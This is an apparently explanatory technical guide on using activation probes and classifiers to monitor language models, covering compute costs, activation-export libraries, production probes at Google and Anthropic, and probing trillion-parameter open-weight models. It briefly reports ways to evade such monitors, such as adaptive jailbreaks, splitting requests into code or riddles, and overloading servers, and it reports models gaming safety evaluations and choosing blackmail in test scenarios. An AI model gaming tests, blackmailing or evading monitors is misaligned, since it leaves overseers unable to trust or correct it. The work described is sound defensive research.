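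McKenzie and colleagues ran a tougher comparison by training probes on synthetic texts and testing them on data from other sources. The probes performed about as well as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters while using roughly a millionth of the compute. Larger models with a classification prompt did better than the probes. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best language model detected about 55% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 43% for the probe.

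### Using activations without training a probe

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* uses activations to check a whole model instead of individual conversations. It takes the last token's activation for each prompt in its 16 harmful–harmless pairs and subtracts the average harmless activation from the average harmful one. It then measures how far apart the two groups lie along that direction:

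separation = (mean of harmful − mean of harmless) / pooled standard deviation

The separation was 5.67 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but only 0.69 for the base model, which has had no safety training. A version with weights edited to remove refusals scored 3.33. An "uncensored" version called DarkIdol scored 5.45, close to the Instruct model, although it complied with 97% of harmful test prompts. A model can evidently keep the distinction between harmful and harmless requests in its activations and still comply with both.

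Across 14 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, greater separation correlated with less compliance (−0.55), but two models that passed the check complied with nearly everything. The separation measurements are also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 4.0 to 10.3 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They are biased upwards because the method chooses the direction and layer using the same prompts on which it measures separation. The check took 10 to 40 seconds per model on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and the paper lists 24 GB consumer cards as sufficient for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

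An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language, much like the verbalizer in Anthropic's audits. It is useful when someone doesn't yet know what to look for. The oracle usually starts as a copy of the model under study. The software adds the activations to the oracle's residual stream at placeholder tokens in the prompt, and the user follows these tokens with a question, such as what secret word the model is hiding.

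The oracle's developers trained it to answer questions about system prompts, to solve classification tasks and to predict the text before or after an activation. Oracles matched or beat the best earlier method in three of four tests that involved finding hidden knowledge or harmful tendencies in fine-tuned models. A public demonstration runs on a T4, an older data-centre GPU that Google's Colab service offers for free.

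An oracle needs no labelled examples for a new question, but each answer takes several passes through a full language model, which is far too much computation to run on every token. It can also give a plausible but false answer, or infer something from the activations that the original model never concluded. If an oracle's answer indicates that a model is hiding a topic, the practitioner can prepare labelled texts about that topic, train a probe and test whether the finding holds on new conversations.

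## Monitoring while the model generates text

Speed matters more for a monitor that runs while the model generates text than for one that reads finished transcripts, because it has to share a GPU with the model, often on a server that handles many users at once. Scoring an activation takes almost no compute, but extracting it from the serving software, which normally discards it immediately, can add a few per cent to the running time or more than double it, depending on the method.

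### What scoring costs

A linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B, whose activations are 8,192 numbers wide, does one multiplication and one addition per number, or about 16,000 operations per token. The forward pass (one run through all the model's layers) takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion per token, so the probe adds roughly one part in 8.5 million to the computation. A separate probe on each of the model's 80 layers would add only about 0.001%.

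The claim that probes save six orders of magnitude of compute comes from McKenzie and colleagues, who compared their probes with language models that read each conversation separately. They fine-tuned some of these models as classifiers and prompted others. Because the prompted models often refused to answer, the researchers gave them two continuations, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other low-stakes, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to them. The table uses their compute formulas, leaving out a small term for attention, as they did.

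| Monitor | Operations per token | Multiple of the probe's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B | 16,384 | 1 |
| Llama 1B | 2 billion | 120,000 |
| Llama 8B | 16 billion | 980,000 |
| Gemma 12B | 24 billion | 1.5 million |
| Gemma 27B | 55 billion | 3.3 million |
| Llama 70B | 140 billion | 8.5 million |

The factor of a million, which applies to the 8B and 12B models, depends on Llama-70B already answering the user, so that its activations require no extra compute. McKenzie and colleagues state this assumption in their appendix. The abstract of the conference version also attributes the savings to reusing the monitored model's activations.

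The probe therefore saves computation only for whoever already runs the model. An outsider who replays the same conversation through Llama-70B must repeat the 140 billion operations, almost nine times as many as an 8B model needs to read the text. Stopping the replay at layer 31, where this probe reads activations, reduces the count to about 54 billion, still more than three times as many as the 8B monitor needs.

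Reusing the model's activations saves memory too. Many services send each prompt to a separate guard model before the main model sees it. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), a model with a probe needed 6.5 to 7.0 GB of GPU memory, while the same model with a guard needed 8.0 to 22.8 GB. The slowest probe was over twice as fast as the pipeline with the smallest guard, which had 780 million parameters. Part of the guard pipeline's delay comes from running the guard first, so a service that ran both models at once would lose less time, but it would still need the extra memory.

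### Why ordinary hooks slow a server

Operation counts leave out the work of moving data, and this is where ordinary PyTorch hooks cause trouble.

During decode, the GPU does little work per pass and can finish an operation before the CPU launches the next one. Serving programs such as vLLM avoid this delay by replaying the pass as a CUDA graph. Since the replay skips Python code, a programmer has to give up the graph to use a Python hook.

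Copying causes a different delay. If the hook moves each activation to system memory immediately, the GPU has to wait for the copy to finish before it can start the next layer. This is called a synchronous copy.

The link between the GPU and the rest of the computer, usually PCIe, also has limited bandwidth. In Llama-3.1-8B, saving the residual stream after each of the 32 layers takes 256 KiB per token, so a 25 GB/s link can export it for about 95,000 tokens per second. Saving seven vectors of the same size per layer instead of one lowers the limit to about 14,000. A data-centre GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second can prefill about 25,000 tokens per second with this model, so it would produce the seven vectors per layer faster than the link could carry them. Decode is much slower, so bandwidth is less of a problem there.

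Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, measured how much time each method, including their own library DMI-Lib, adds to a single pass. They processed 64 texts of 128 tokens with Qwen3-1.7B, then generated ten more tokens for each. They probably used an RTX 4090, since they list a workstation with these cards for their small-scale tests.

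| Method | Time added to prefill | Time added to decode | Source of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch hooks | 114.4% | 116.7% | Synchronous copies and no CUDA graph |
| Transformers' hidden-state output | 106.2% | 11.3% | Synchronous copies |
| DMI-Lib with Python callbacks | 21.6% | 63.7% | No CUDA graph |
| Complete DMI-Lib | 1.4% | 5.1% | Small remaining cost of copying |

Synchronous copies slow the model most during prefill, when it processes 8,192 tokens at once and there is a lot to copy. Losing the CUDA graph matters more during decode, when each pass handles only 64 tokens and launching operations takes up a larger share of the time.

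### How DMI-Lib exports activations

DMI-Lib, an open-source library, works with Transformers and vLLM. It gets activations to system memory in four steps:

1. **Hook point.** The programmer inserts a small module wherever an activation is wanted. The module returns its input unchanged and launches a GPU operation that copies it elsewhere on the card. No Python runs during the pass, so the copy can be part of the CUDA graph. Unlike a PyTorch hook, a hook point can also sit inside a module.
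2. **Ring buffer.** The copy goes into a reserved block of GPU memory, which the software fills from beginning to end and then reuses from the beginning. A second, smaller buffer records where each copy is, how long it is and whether it is complete. The CPU keeps its own list of which request and tokens each copy belongs to.
3. **Asynchronous export.** A separate CPU thread watches for completed copies and moves them to system memory in batches while the GPU continues with the model. Other threads then match each activation to its request and can write it to a database.
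4. **Overload policy.** When the buffer fills faster than the CPU can empty it, the default policy makes the model wait, so no data goes missing. The best-effort policy stops observing some requests instead. It can skip the newest ones, or give priority to those that match a pattern the operator has set.

In a test with Qwen3-0.6B, reading the residual stream this way didn't change the model's output. Hooks on attention queries and keys caused small differences in bfloat16 because they prevented the compiler from merging some operations.

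Yu and colleagues tested batch processing on an H100 with 80 GB of memory, using three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. With seven hooks per layer, DMI-Lib made the run 0.4 to 6.8% slower, PyTorch hooks made it 34.0 to 59.8% slower, and NNsight made it 54.1 to 71.2% slower. When DMI-Lib read only one hidden state per layer, plus the final normalised state and the logits, the run was 1.0 to 3.3% slower. These tests stored the activations in an in-memory database. In a separate test with the 4B model, a database on disk added 4.9% to the running time, compared with 1.3% for one in memory.

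The ring buffer also takes up GPU memory that the server could use for requests. With a 2 GB buffer, an H100 running a compiled 14B model could handle 116 requests at once instead of 124.

A live server is harder to monitor because requests arrive at irregular times and users notice delays. Yu and colleagues exported every layer's hidden states from vLLM and found an average slowdown of about 6% at moderate load. They list both an H100 and RTX 4090s among their equipment but don't specify which they used for the live tests. DMI-Lib increased the time per output token by less than 10% at up to 16 requests per second. The debug feature of TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's serving software, roughly doubled the time per token at low load. vLLM Hook, an IBM plug-in, performed worst. Even at one request per second, users waited 152 to 252 milliseconds for the first token instead of 12 to 34.

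The vLLM Hook result is out of date, because Yu and colleagues tested an early version that made synchronous copies and prevented vLLM from using CUDA graphs. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a redesigned version in *vLLM Hook v1* that records the capture step inside the CUDA graph by default. They claim that it slows decoding only slightly but give no measurements. The plug-in can capture selected layers and tokens, which is usually enough for a probe. In one of its examples, a probe reads the last token of the prompt to estimate whether an AI agent is about to follow an instruction that an attacker has planted in a tool's output. vLLM-Lens, another plug-in for vLLM, is more relevant to the larger models in the next section.

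### What happens when the export can't keep up

Asynchronous copying can smooth out short bursts, but it can't increase the PCIe link's bandwidth. Yu and colleagues tested this limit by running only prefill, the phase that produces activations fastest. They don't name the GPU for these tests either.

With a small set of hooks, DMI-Lib made prefill 12.9 to 31.6% slower. With 325 hooks, including the full table of attention scores, it made prefill 575 to 726% slower, so a one-minute prefill would take seven or eight minutes. PyTorch hooks were only slightly worse, at 807%. A larger ring buffer delayed the slowdown but did not prevent it.

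Dropping some requests reduced the overhead from 692% to 55.8% in one test. That is still a large slowdown, although Yu and colleagues describe inference as unaffected. Dropping requests also suits a safety monitor poorly, because conversations go unchecked when the server is busiest, and an attacker could make it busy on purpose. Reading less from every conversation is safer. Reducing the number of active hooks instead resulted in an overhead between 0.4% and 16.9%, and a linear probe needs only one layer anyway.

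### Scoring on the GPU

Once a monitor's weights are fixed, the GPU can calculate the score and export it instead of the activations. In a model of width 8,192, an activation takes 16 KB per token at 16 bits per number, while the score takes 2 bytes, so this shrinks the exported data by a factor of 8,192. Exporting activations is still useful for collecting training data, or for testing a new probe later without replaying the conversations.

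In *GATEWATCH*, Spanioli and David (2026) built a system that evaluates monitors inside vLLM on the GPU. Each monitor is a short logical rule about sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. A feature fires when its value exceeds a threshold, and a rule can check whether it fired at the last token, at any token or at least twice.

In one illustration, a spam monitor flags a message if a feature for offers fired anywhere in it and a feature for personal address did not fire at the last token. The monitor flags "Get your free prize" but not "Thanks, John", because the second message ends with a name.

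A rule with up to five logic gates has at most six yes-or-no inputs, and so at most 64 combinations of inputs. The software stores the result for every combination in advance and looks up the right one. The average rule uses 3.8 features and takes 26 KiB, including the encoder rows that compute those features.

These rules are less accurate than ordinary probes. The table gives average results for Gemma-2-9B on 24 text classification tasks, such as recognising spam, sentiment or a correct answer to a science question.

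| Classifier | Accuracy | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 83.8% | 113 KiB |
| Probe on all 16,384 features of one SAE | 81.7% | 113 MiB |
| GateWatch, up to five gates | 80.5% | 26 KiB |

The comparison favours GateWatch, which could use every token and all 42 layers, while the other classifiers used only the last token at layer 20. When GateWatch used only that token and layer, its accuracy fell to 74.0%. It beat the SAE probe by an average of 2.6 percentage points on tasks that depend on what a text contains, but was 5.6 points worse on tasks that depend on relationships between sentences or ideas. Its main advantage is that a person can read the whole rule, though the feature descriptions are machine-written and sometimes wrong. None of the tasks involved monitoring live conversations.

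The speed tests are more useful for planning a live monitor, because Spanioli and David ran several kinds of probe in the same system. They ran 1,000 classifiers at a time on one A100 with 80 GB of memory.

| 1,000 classifiers | What they read | Throughput kept | KV cache space kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, scored after the pass | Layer 20, last token | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| Linear, scored after the pass | All layers, average over tokens | 85.1% | 76.5% |
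| Linear, scored layer by layer | All layers, average over tokens | 95.8% | 99.3% |
| Small neural networks | All layers, average over tokens | 81.3% | 68.5% |
| GateWatch | All layers, all tokens | 97.1% | 99.8% |

The second and third rows use the same kind of probe but score the activations at different times. In the second row, the software keeps the residual streams of all 42 layers until the pass ends. In the third, it adds each layer's contribution to the score as soon as that layer has run and can then discard the vector. This reduces the data it keeps for each request from 588 KiB to 3.9 KiB. Most of the efficiency therefore comes from scoring layer by layer, which works as well for linear probes as for logical rules.

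Averages can hide occasional long waits. At eight requests per second, GateWatch lengthened the slowest 1% of decode times by 5.5%, compared with 8.4% for linear probes scored layer by layer and 23.7% for the neural networks.

These tests measure only computational overhead. Spanioli and David had 48 real GateWatch monitors and generated the rest artificially, and they gave many of the other probes random weights. This is reasonable because the amount of computation doesn't depend on the weights' values. But the results come from one model on one GPU, and few services would need 1,000 monitors. A service that runs one linear probe on one layer should lose very little speed if it computes the score on the GPU.

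### Updating the score token by token

A live monitor first scores the prompt after prefill and then updates the score with every new token. For a mean, the software only needs the sum of the token scores and their number. For a maximum, it keeps the highest score so far. An attention probe seems to need all the earlier tokens again, because its weights must sum to one, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, point out that this isn't necessary. The software can keep two running sums for each attention head:

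N ← N + e^(q·h) × (v·h)

D ← D + e^(q·h)

Here h is the new token's activation, and q and v are the probe's two learned vectors. The current score is N/D, however long the text is.

Training a monitor to work during generation is harder than training one for finished transcripts, because the labels usually apply to whole conversations. A harmful reply may begin with a few harmless sentences, and a probe trained to predict "harmful" from the first word learns to treat those sentences as harmful too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with this in its probes for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

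The training method averages the probe's scores over a sliding window of neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token can't cause the whole exchange to be flagged. It also weights the training loss towards the tokens that matter most for recognising harm, which lets the probe score the opening of a reply as harmless and raise the score later. Both changes were crucial to the probe's performance in the reported tests.

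The probes can read several layers at once by joining the layers' activations into one long vector. Scoring this vector adds little computation. For Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers and a width of 5,376, scoring all the layers together would take about 670,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 54 billion for the forward pass.

### Long prompts in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests are hard to distinguish from legitimate security work and somewhat resemble ordinary programming questions. The researchers report that their findings informed probes that Google has since deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

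Their main difficulty was with long prompts. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on them, and training on long prompts took more than ten times the resources for similar results. McKenzie and colleagues had seen a small version of this problem. Their probe's score could fall when they put a request for instructions on harassing people after a request for a Barcelona itinerary.

An attention probe can miss a short passage in a long prompt because the passage's share of the total weight shrinks as the prompt grows. Suppose 20 tokens describe an attack and each has a weight of e⁵, or about 148, before the weights are scaled to sum to one. All other tokens have a weight of 1. The attack receives 86% of the total weight in a 500-token prompt, but less than 3% in a 100,000-token prompt. Kramár and colleagues also found that attention probes raised too many false alarms on long texts.

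Their alternative, MultiMax, replaces the weighted average with a maximum:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is token j's activation after a small neural network has transformed it, and each of several heads h has its own learned vector vₕ. Each head uses only its highest-scoring token, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute the result. The researchers finally selected a version that takes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one, which makes it less sensitive to single tokens.

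The best probes made about as many errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro prompted to classify the same texts, and fewer than the smaller Flash Lite. They cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, counting only the probe's own computation, since Gemini produces the activations anyway. The error measure combines missed attacks and false alarms, and gives the most weight to false alarms on harmless prompts unrelated to cybersecurity.

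The probes needed both a better architecture and varied training data. The researchers also trained each design from many random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. Jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and conversations with several turns remained difficult. The new methods did not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt their prompts to the monitor.

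### Combining a probe with a language model

Probes take little compute but are less accurate than the best language models, so several teams use them to decide which conversations a language model should check. In such a cascade, the probe's threshold can be low because an alarm only triggers a second check.

McKenzie and colleagues' cascade sent a language model the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the model's scores with the probe's. With a fine-tuned 8B Llama, checking 40% of conversations gave the same AUROC as using Llama alone on all of them. Adding a fine-tuned 1B Gemma improved on the probe's results even though Gemma alone was worse than the probe, so the two must make partly different mistakes. The cascade didn't beat the prompted 70B model but came close with much less compute.

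This selection rule suits the test data better than real traffic. The test sets were balanced, so the median score lay near the border between the two classes. If only one conversation in a hundred is high-stakes, the median conversation is clearly harmless, and the language model would check the wrong cases. A live system also can't wait for all the scores before choosing which conversations to check.

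Kramár and colleagues instead used two fixed thresholds on the probe's score. Prompts that score below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one count as attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest. Sending Flash 8% of prompts produced fewer errors than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide. A cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone also had a lower error.

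Anthropic's earlier classifiers added 23% to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38% of real traffic. One checked prompts and another checked replies, so an attacker could hide a request in pieces of computer code or have the model reply in riddles. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with a version of Claude Haiku that reads each reply together with its prompt. This was harder to evade but cost 50% more.

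They then added a smaller model that reads every exchange first and passes about 10% of them to the second classifier. Together with newer models and faster software, this cut the system's compute by a factor of 5.4. Updating the second classifier alone accounted for a factor of 3, so adding the smaller model explains only part of the reduction.

Most of the remaining computation came from the first stage. The small model used about a third as much compute per exchange as the large one but had to process every exchange. If the large model uses 1 unit of compute for each exchange it processes, then averaged over all exchanges the small model uses 0.33 units and the large one 0.1, so the small model accounts for about 77% of the total.

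A linear probe removes almost all of this 77%. In the final system, the probe reads every exchange, and a language model combined with a probe checks the exchanges it flags. Cunningham and colleagues report that this system costs one eighth as much as the cascade without probes and less than a fortieth as much as the single Haiku classifier. Replacing the first stage alone would explain only a fourfold saving, so the final system probably also passes on fewer exchanges or checks them more cheaply. If the original 23% is a fair starting point, the final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running the model.

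When Anthropic tried the system on real traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Even if every flag was wrong, the false-alarm rate can't be higher than that. The flag rate doesn't measure how many dangerous exchanges the system missed. The evidence on that comes from more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break the system, in which no single method drew detailed answers to all eight test questions.

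## Working with open-weight models too large for one GPU

A probe trained on an 8-billion-parameter model can only detect what that model does, and researchers have found some worrying behaviour only in models about a hundred times larger. Those models run on many GPUs, often across several machines. To read an activation, the practitioner has to know which GPU holds it and pay for all the GPUs running the model.

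### Whether findings on small models carry over

Read and colleagues (2026) worked with the Model Transparency Team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They gave open-weight models invented scenarios with an opportunity to misbehave. GLM-5, a model of about 745 billion parameters from the Chinese company Zhipu, showed signs of evaluation gaming, or behaving better because it thinks it is being tested. Kimi K2.5, with a trillion parameters, showed evaluation awareness. The researchers did not find the same in smaller models.

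Awareness of being tested doesn't always lead a model to game the test. In a scenario that gives the model a chance to blackmail someone, Kimi K2.5 mentioned being tested in about a quarter of its runs, but it chose blackmail about as often in those runs as in the others. A monitor for awareness would therefore have flagged many runs in which awareness made little visible difference to what the model did. In a different scenario, the model mentioned a test only about 7% of the time.

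Later model versions may behave differently. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports results from Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory that used a version of Anthropic's misalignment test. Kimi K2.6 recognised the test and adjusted its responses in 60% of cases, and GLM 5.1 did so in 39%. These figures can't be compared directly with the 25% for Kimi K2.5, which counts only what the model wrote.

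There is also some evidence of a gradual trend. Longterm Wiki, a secondary reference site, describes a power law between evaluation awareness and size across 15 open-weight models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in size multiplies awareness by the same factor. The largest model is less than a tenth the size of GLM-5, so extending the curve to GLM-5 is speculative.

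The effect of model size is also hard to separate from other causes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites Devbunova's (2026) warning that prompt format can confound evidence from probes. A larger model may represent that format more clearly.

A model's training matters as well as its size. Bharadwaj notes that newer open-weight models mention evaluation more often, which makes them look safer than they are, and compares two 32-billion-parameter OLMo models that differ only in the later one's additional training. Those two models are the same size, whereas Kimi K2.5 and a small Llama model differ in size, age, training data and developer.

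Whether a model notices a test can depend as much on the prompt as on the model. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open-weight models in similar scenarios and found that most rarely mentioned a test. Removing instructions that asked models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated awareness of the test even in capable models. A researcher who leaves out such instructions could wrongly conclude that a large model does not tend to notice tests.

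A larger model is most useful when the monitored property depends on the model's own behaviour. If the monitor only has to detect harmful prompts, a small model may be enough, since Oldfield and colleagues' best scores differed by 1.5 points between a 1B and an 8B Llama model.

Before renting GPUs, the practitioner can run the scenarios on a hosted version of the large model and count how often the behaviour occurs. This doesn't require activations, and the rate can be used to estimate how many transcripts the study needs. Collecting 100 positive examples takes about 400 runs if the behaviour occurs in 25% of them, and about 1,400 if it occurs in 7%.

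### Where the activations are

Software can divide a model among GPUs in several ways, and large models often need more than one of them.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer. In the MLP, for example, each GPU stores some of the neurons and calculates only their contribution to the update. The GPUs then exchange their contributions and add them up:

r′ = r + u₁ + u₂ + … + u_G

Here r is the residual stream before the MLP, and u₁ to u_G are the contributions from the G GPUs. Suppose r is (1.0, 2.0), the first GPU calculates (0.3, −0.1) and the second calculates (0.2, 0.4). After the exchange, both GPUs hold the sum, (1.5, 2.3), so a monitor can read the updated residual stream from either one.

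A hook placed before the exchange would copy (0.3, −0.1), which has the right shape but is only part of the update. Values inside the layer also stay split across the GPUs. If four GPUs share 64 attention heads, each computes 16, so a probe on one head has to read from the GPU that computes that head.

One can check a hook by running a small model on one GPU, then on two with tensor parallelism, and comparing the saved vectors. They should agree except for small rounding differences, because two GPUs add the numbers in a different order than one does.

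Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU, or each group of GPUs, a block of consecutive layers. Kimi K2.5 has 61 layers, so with four groups, each holds 15 or 16. Each group passes the residual stream to the next. An activation from layer 40 exists only on the third group, so a hook for it has to run there.

A linear probe on several layers still works across groups because its score is a sum with one part for each layer. Each group can add up the parts for its own layers and send a single number. An attention probe on several layers needs slightly more traffic because each group has to send two partial scores per token, one for the weight and one for the value.

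Tensor parallelism requires GPUs to exchange data much more often than pipeline parallelism does. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, and tensor parallelism normally requires two exchanges in each, one after attention and one after the MLP, for a total of 160 per forward pass. A pipeline of two GPUs needs only one transfer, of 16 KB per token. Pipeline parallelism therefore suits gaming cards connected by ordinary PCIe slots, although one card sits idle while the other works unless the software keeps several batches in progress.

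Hook code written for a single GPU needs few changes to run on a machine with several GPUs. Setting `device_map="auto"` in Transformers distributes the layers among the available cards. The saved vector stays on the card that holds its layer, so the programmer has to move either the vector or the probe so that both are on the same device.

### Why mixture-of-experts models need so much memory

GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 are mixture-of-experts models. In most layers, many smaller networks called experts replace the single MLP, and a component called the router picks a few of them for each token:

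r′ = r + Σ gₑ·Eₑ(r)

The sum covers only the chosen experts. Eₑ(r) is the output of expert e, and gₑ is the weight the router gives it. In Kimi K2.5, such a layer has 384 experts, of which the router picks eight for each token, plus one shared expert that processes every token.

Kimi K2.5 uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. This takes about 64 billion operations, less than half the 140 billion for Llama 70B. As in smaller mixture-of-experts models, the experts that a token doesn't use still have to stay in memory, so a study of Kimi K2.5 needs many GPUs mainly to store the weights.

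With expert parallelism, each GPU stores different experts. The software sends each token's vector to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts, then collects and adds the results. The residual stream is still one vector per token, so a probe on it works as it would in an ordinary model.

Activations inside an expert are much less convenient to probe. If the router spread tokens evenly, each expert would process about 2% of them, and a probe on one expert would have no input for the rest. The router's choice of expert can also be informative, but recording it requires a hook on the router.

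### How vLLM-Lens keeps requests apart

vLLM-Lens is AISI's open-source plug-in for capturing activations while vLLM runs a model. It supports tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism, as well as data parallelism, in which several complete copies of the model handle different requests.

vLLM combines tokens from many requests into one forward pass, so the main difficulty is working out which vector belongs to which request. Suppose request A is in prefill with five tokens, B is generating one token, and C is in prefill with three. The layer returns nine vectors in a single array. vLLM's records contain the boundaries 0, 5, 6 and 9 and the order of the requests, which is enough to assign the first five vectors to A, the sixth to B and the last three to C.

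The user asks for activations separately in each request by listing the layers to save. Cooney's *vLLM-lens*, the package's documentation, describes what happens next:

1. The plug-in attaches PyTorch hooks to those layers if they aren't already there.
2. During each pass, the hooks copy the request's vectors from one GPU in each tensor-parallel group, since the others hold identical copies.
3. The plug-in moves the vectors to system memory and compresses them without loss.
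4. When the reply is complete, the plug-in collects the vectors, removes any surplus and returns the rest with the text.

The surplus arises because vLLM sometimes computes a few tokens past the end of a reply. vLLM discards those tokens, and the plug-in has to discard their activations too, or the vectors would no longer match the text.

The plug-in can also change activations, which is called steering. It must make the same change on every GPU in a tensor-parallel group, because changing only one copy of the residual stream would make the copies differ. AISI's Model Transparency Team has used steering on GLM-5 to replicate Anthropic's attempts to suppress evaluation awareness, which outsiders could not do on a closed model.

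The same batch can include ordinary prompts, requests that save activations for a probe, and requests that pass activations to an activation oracle. Researchers often generated text with vLLM and then loaded the model again in Transformers to study its activations. Avoiding the second load saves a lot of time with a trillion-parameter model.

vLLM-Lens can read and change only the residual stream. Cooney notes that any other hook requires editing the source code and recommends NNsight or TransformerLens to people who need more flexibility. That is rarely a problem for someone training an ordinary probe, but it rules out studies of individual attention heads or the router without extra programming.

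### How fast it is

The developers compared several tools by generating replies to 1,000 prompts with OPT-30B, an older Meta model, on one GPU. Each tool saved one layer's residual stream for every token.

| Compared with | Result for vLLM-Lens |
|---|---|
| vLLM without saving activations | About 20% slower |
| Transformers | 8.1 times faster |
| NNsight with vLLM, version 0.6.3 | 10.6 times faster |
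| TransformerLens | 44.8 times faster |

Most of the gain over Transformers probably comes from vLLM itself, which the developers describe as roughly ten times faster. The comparison also favours vLLM-Lens, because the developers ran it on the cluster where they had optimised the plug-in.

NNsight's disadvantage may already be smaller. In a provisional test, a development version of NNsight was as fast as vLLM-Lens on one GPU but took 1.9 times as long on four. Testing the current versions would help someone choose between them. The 20% slowdown can't be compared directly with DMI-Lib's smaller figures, because the models, hardware and amount of saved data were different.

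The tests on larger models are closer to a real study. The developers applied three lie-detection probes to 371 role-playing transcripts on machines with four H100 GPUs each. The last column shows the time multiplied by the number of GPUs in use.

| Model | Parameters | GPUs | Division of the model | Time | GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 2 | Each layer over 2 GPUs | 1 min 58 s | 4 |
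| GPT-OSS 120B | 120 billion | 4 | Each layer over 4 GPUs | 1 min 56 s | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 16 | 4 groups of 4 GPUs | 3 min 22 s | 54 |
| GLM-5, 8-bit | 745 billion | 20 | 5 groups of 4 GPUs | 5 min 43 s | 114 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 16 | 4 groups of 4 GPUs | 4 min 26 s | 71 |

Kimi K2.5 took a little over twice as long as Gemma 3 27B but used 18 times as many GPU-minutes. The table doesn't show how well the probes detected lies in each model.

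### Keeping the data manageable

Kimi K2.5's residual stream has 7,168 numbers, so one token's activation at one layer takes 14 KB at 16 bits per number. Saving every token's activation for 3,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens takes 43 GB for one layer and 2.6 TB for all 61 layers. Saving only each transcript's average activation at every fourth layer, as in the first of the two runs recommended earlier, takes about 650 MB.

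Saving activations for fewer tokens also makes the run faster. According to *vLLM Hook*, IBM's documentation for its plug-in, capturing only the last token takes much less time than capturing all of them, and the delay doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. vLLM also has a built-in way to extract hidden states, but IBM says this requires loading an additional small model, which leaves less memory for the KV cache.

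Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need far more data than probes. Goodfire, a company that specialises in studying models' internals, describes in *interpretability infra at frontier scale* how it modified an inference server to collect 3 billion activations from Kimi K2 Thinking in one night. If each activation is a single vector of 7,168 numbers at 16 bits, the collection takes up 43 TB, a thousand times as much as one layer's activations for the 3,000 transcripts.

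### How many GPUs a model needs

The table gives the approximate number of data-centre GPUs that each of four models needs. The estimates assume the weights fill at most 85% of the combined memory, leaving the rest for the KV cache and working memory. The counts are rounded up to 1, 2, 4 or a multiple of 8, because the larger machines that providers rent out usually have eight GPUs. As before, 8-bit formats count as 8.5 bits per weight and 4-bit formats as 4.5.

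| Model | GPU | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | H100 (80 GB) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| | H200 (141 GB) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | H100 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| | H200 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| GLM-5 | H100 | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| | H200 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | H100 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| | H200 | 24 | 16 | 8 |

Fitting the model into one machine is worth some effort, because connections between GPUs are much faster within a machine than across machines, and the software is easier to set up. At 4 bits, Kimi K2.5 fits on eight H200s with over 500 GB to spare. The practitioner should then train the probe with the model at 4 bits.

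### What a study of a trillion-parameter model costs

The cost of renting is simple to calculate:

cost = GPUs × hours × price per GPU-hour

Suppose a researcher wants to train and test a probe on 3,000 transcripts from Kimi K2.5 using 16 H100s. Based on AISI's result for 371 transcripts, each run that saves activations would take 36 minutes if the time grows in proportion to the number of transcripts. The other times below are assumptions.

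| Step | Hours |
|---|---|
| Loading the model and checking the hooks | 3.0 |
| Generating 3,000 replies of 1,000 tokens, at 1,000 tokens per second | 0.8 |
| First run, to compare layers | 0.6 |
| Second run, to save every token at the best layer | 0.6 |
| New test set and repeats of failed runs | 3.0 |
| Total | 8.0 |

This comes to 128 GPU-hours. Rental prices vary by provider, region and contract length, so the rates here are illustrative. The study would cost $256 at $2 per GPU-hour, $512 at $4 and $1,024 at $8. Even the highest total is less than a quarter of the August price of one RTX 5090.

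Setting up, testing and repeating failed runs take three-quarters of the time. A researcher can reduce this by developing the complete procedure on a small model and renting the large machine only once the code works. Storage and data transfer may cost extra.

Downloading weights while renting GPUs can also waste money. Kimi K2.5's weights take up about 1.06 TB at 8 bits, so downloading them at 100 MB per second takes about three hours. If all 16 GPUs sit idle during that time at $4 per GPU-hour, the wait costs about $190. It is cheaper to download the weights to the provider's storage with an ordinary machine before starting the GPUs.

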